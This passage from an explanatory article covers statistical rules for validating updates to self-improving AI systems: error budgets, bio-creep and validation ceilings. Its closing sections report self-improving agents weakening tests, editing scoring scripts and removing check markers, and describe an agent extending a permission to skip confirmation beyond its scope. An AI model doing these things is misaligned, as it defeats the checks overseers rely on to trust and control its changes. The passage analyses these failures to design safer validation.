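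| Screening, then a test at 5% for each change | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test within the error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject every change | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Screening alone was unreliable, and every run with a false acceptance included a change that made the program worse. But the final scores differed by only about two points, and the error budget did no better than a separate 5% test for each change. With the stricter accuracy requirement, even screening alone made no false acceptances. All three rules that could accept changes then ended with the same score.

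The separate tests had a much lower error rate than the 87% calculated above for 40 useless changes. That calculation assumes that every proposal is useless and that each test passes useless changes 5% of the time, the most its level allows. In the experiment, some proposals were clearly good or bad, and a betting test with a limit on its length may pass useless changes less than 5% of the time.

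Wu and colleagues also simulated systems that proposed a mix of helpful, useless and harmful changes. With the error budget, 0.15% to 0.20% of runs had a false acceptance, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% with separate 5% tests. Almost all of this difference came from useless but harmless changes. The budget also rejected more helpful changes, which lowered final scores in all four settings. In one setting, it used 20% more pairs and adopted 5.03 helpful changes per run, compared with 5.36 for the separate tests.

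So the budget is a poor choice if a false acceptance only wastes a little effort. Its advantage is that the limit holds for any mixture of proposals, including one where separate tests would fail badly. This matters more when a bad change could be dangerous or hard to undo.

A third experiment applied the method to an image classifier. The first candidate, trained further at a lower learning rate, was right on 3,941 test draws where the current version was wrong, and wrong on 954 where the current version was right, so the system adopted it. The next candidate had gained 0.43 percentage points on the development images, but on fresh draws the corresponding counts were 401 and 405, so the system kept the current version. On a separate set of images, the rejected candidate was only 0.04 points better than the current version. A single run with two decisions shows that the procedure works in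 practice, but it can't confirm the 5% limit.

### Approvals that dry up and standards that slip

Since the allowances keep shrinking, a system with a fixed amount of evidence per attempt will eventually stop improving. Suppose it bets half its money on each of at most 20 scenarios. A candidate that wins all 20 ends with 1.5^20, or about 3,325. For δ = 5%, the thirteenth attempt requires 3,640, so even a perfect candidate can't pass from then on.

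Wu and colleagues prove more generally that if the strength of the evidence in each attempt has a fixed upper limit, the expected number of acceptances over the system's life is finite. A developer can avoid this by collecting more evidence as time goes on. Restarting the budget would also make more approvals possible, but ten budgets of 5% allow up to a 50% chance of a false acceptance.

Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon encountered this problem in 2021, when they designed automatic rules for approving updates to medical prediction software. One rule limited the chance of ever approving a bad update, and they noted that approvals become harder to obtain as the error allowance runs out. Wu and colleagues describe this study as a main forerunner of their work.

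They also studied *bio-creep*, a gradual decline through approved updates. It can occur when a rule requires only that each update be not much worse than the last approved version. If each update may raise a system's failure probability by up to 0.1 percentage points, a failure probability of 1% could reach 3% after 20 updates, even though every update met the rule. Comparing each update with the original version would limit the total decline to 0.1 points, but the system could still lose any improvements made since then.

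Regulators have handled the problem differently. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration favours approving a plan for future changes, called an algorithmic change protocol, along with the original product. China's regulator does not allow medical algorithms to keep learning in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. An algorithm that the manufacturer retrains on new data needs a new review if its performance differs significantly from that of the last registered version.

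Comparing each new version with a fixed reference version makes it harder for small declines to add up unnoticed. But finding no statistically significant difference is weak evidence that nothing has changed. With 400 test cases for each version, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87% would usually not be significant.

### A ceiling on validated improvement

An agent that modifies its harness to fix its failures may break tasks that it used to complete. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out when such a change is an overall improvement. Let Z be the current failure rate and L the amount that better results on failed tasks add to the average score. Let D be the average size of the change in performance, up or down, on tasks where the agent succeeded. Then

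overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D.

If the agent fails 30% of tasks and D is at most 5%, the change can lower the overall success rate by up to 0.7 × 5%, or 3.5 percentage points. It is certain to raise the rate if it fixes more than about 12% of the failed tasks, since that adds more than 3.5 points.

Cai and colleagues propose a rule that estimates L and D from a sample. It accepts a change only if L is large enough to cover the greatest loss that the limit on D permits, plus the possible errors in the estimates. Like Wu and colleagues' method, it limits the total chance of error across the whole series of changes. With high probability, the final agent then beats the first by at least the sum of the gains guaranteed at each step.

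This rule cannot approve any change once the agent's success rate is high enough. Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of tasks, the limit on D is 5%, and the estimates could be off by one percentage point in total. Fixing every remaining failure would add 5 points, but the rule requires a gain of more than 5.75 points, with 4.75 to cover possible losses and one to cover errors in the estimates. If every task either succeeds or fails, the rule can approve a change only when the success rate is below 0.99/1.05, or about 94.3%.

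This ceiling comes from the rule, so the agent could still improve beyond it. A second rule uses the losses measured for each candidate instead of the largest permitted loss, and can approve changes that the first rule must reject. It needs more evidence as the agent gets closer to a perfect score, because the remaining gains become smaller. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, halving the distance to a perfect score at least doubles the minimum number of runs that any reliable rule needs.

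In practice, a shortage of evidence can stop progress long before the ceiling. Cai and colleagues generated 288 changes to an agent that solves data-science problems, and only two passed validation on 48 tasks. When they later tested the changes on other tasks, between 26% and 39% appeared to meet the target for improvement, depending on how the agent had generated them. Further runs confirmed that at least one rejected change improved performance on the later tasks by 5.6 points or more. The percentages have wide margins of error, but they suggest that testing was a bigger obstacle than finding good changes.

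### Average improvement and safety

These guarantees all concern average scores, and a change can raise the average while adding a rare, severe failure. Suppose a change makes an agent 2 points better at its tasks but also makes it delete a user's files once in 100,000 uses. There is a 55% chance that the 59,000 pairs in the earlier example include no such case. Even if one occurs, it barely affects the average, so the system will probably still adopt the change. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem puts no limit on catastrophic losses.

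The developer could use the failure probability itself as the score. For a system that fails once in 10,000 scenarios, the exact test for the first attempt needs at least six scenarios in which only the current version fails. Even if the new version never fails, the developer would need about 93,000 pairs for a 90% chance of seeing six. The result would also only compare the two versions, so one that fails in 5% of scenarios would count as an improvement on one that fails in 10%.

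The same budget can also be used to enforce an absolute requirement. Suppose each candidate must pass a number of fresh tests without a failure, and the developer wants at most a 5% chance of ever approving one that fails in at least 1% of scenarios. With the allowances above, the first candidate needs 368 clean tests, the twentieth 900 and the thousandth 1,673. This solves the problem from the end of the previous section, where every new attempt gave an unsafe design another chance to pass. The extra testing is modest, since even the thousandth candidate needs less than five times as many tests as the first.

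None of this works if the system can change its own test. Shah and Kathrotia cite audits in which self-improving agents weakened tests or edited scoring scripts that they had permission to change. Similarly, an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers used to check it. Wu and colleagues require the scoring program, the fresh scenarios, the test and the record of spent allowances to stay out of the system's reach. Their guarantee therefore covers a narrower kind of self-modification than Schmidhuber's, since a Gödel machine may rewrite even its proof searcher once it has proved that this is useful.

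The guarantee also ends when the objective changes. If a developer adds a penalty for privacy violations after ten updates, the earlier tests don't guarantee that those updates improved the new score. A shift in the scenarios also weakens the guarantee. Cai and colleagues show how to subtract the shift from the guaranteed gain, so if the mix of tasks shifts by 3%, up to 3 points of that gain may disappear. The system's own updates can cause a shift, for example if a more capable agent attracts harder requests. The developer would then need a limit on the shift before releasing the update.

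An agent can also start using an update in ways that nobody tested. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of self-evolving agents, point out that an update being useful does not mean the agent is permitted to use it more widely. For example, an agent might save a note that it may skip a confirmation step in one project, and later apply the note to every project. A test in the original project would not cover this, so they recommend checking safety again when the agent reuses what it has stored.
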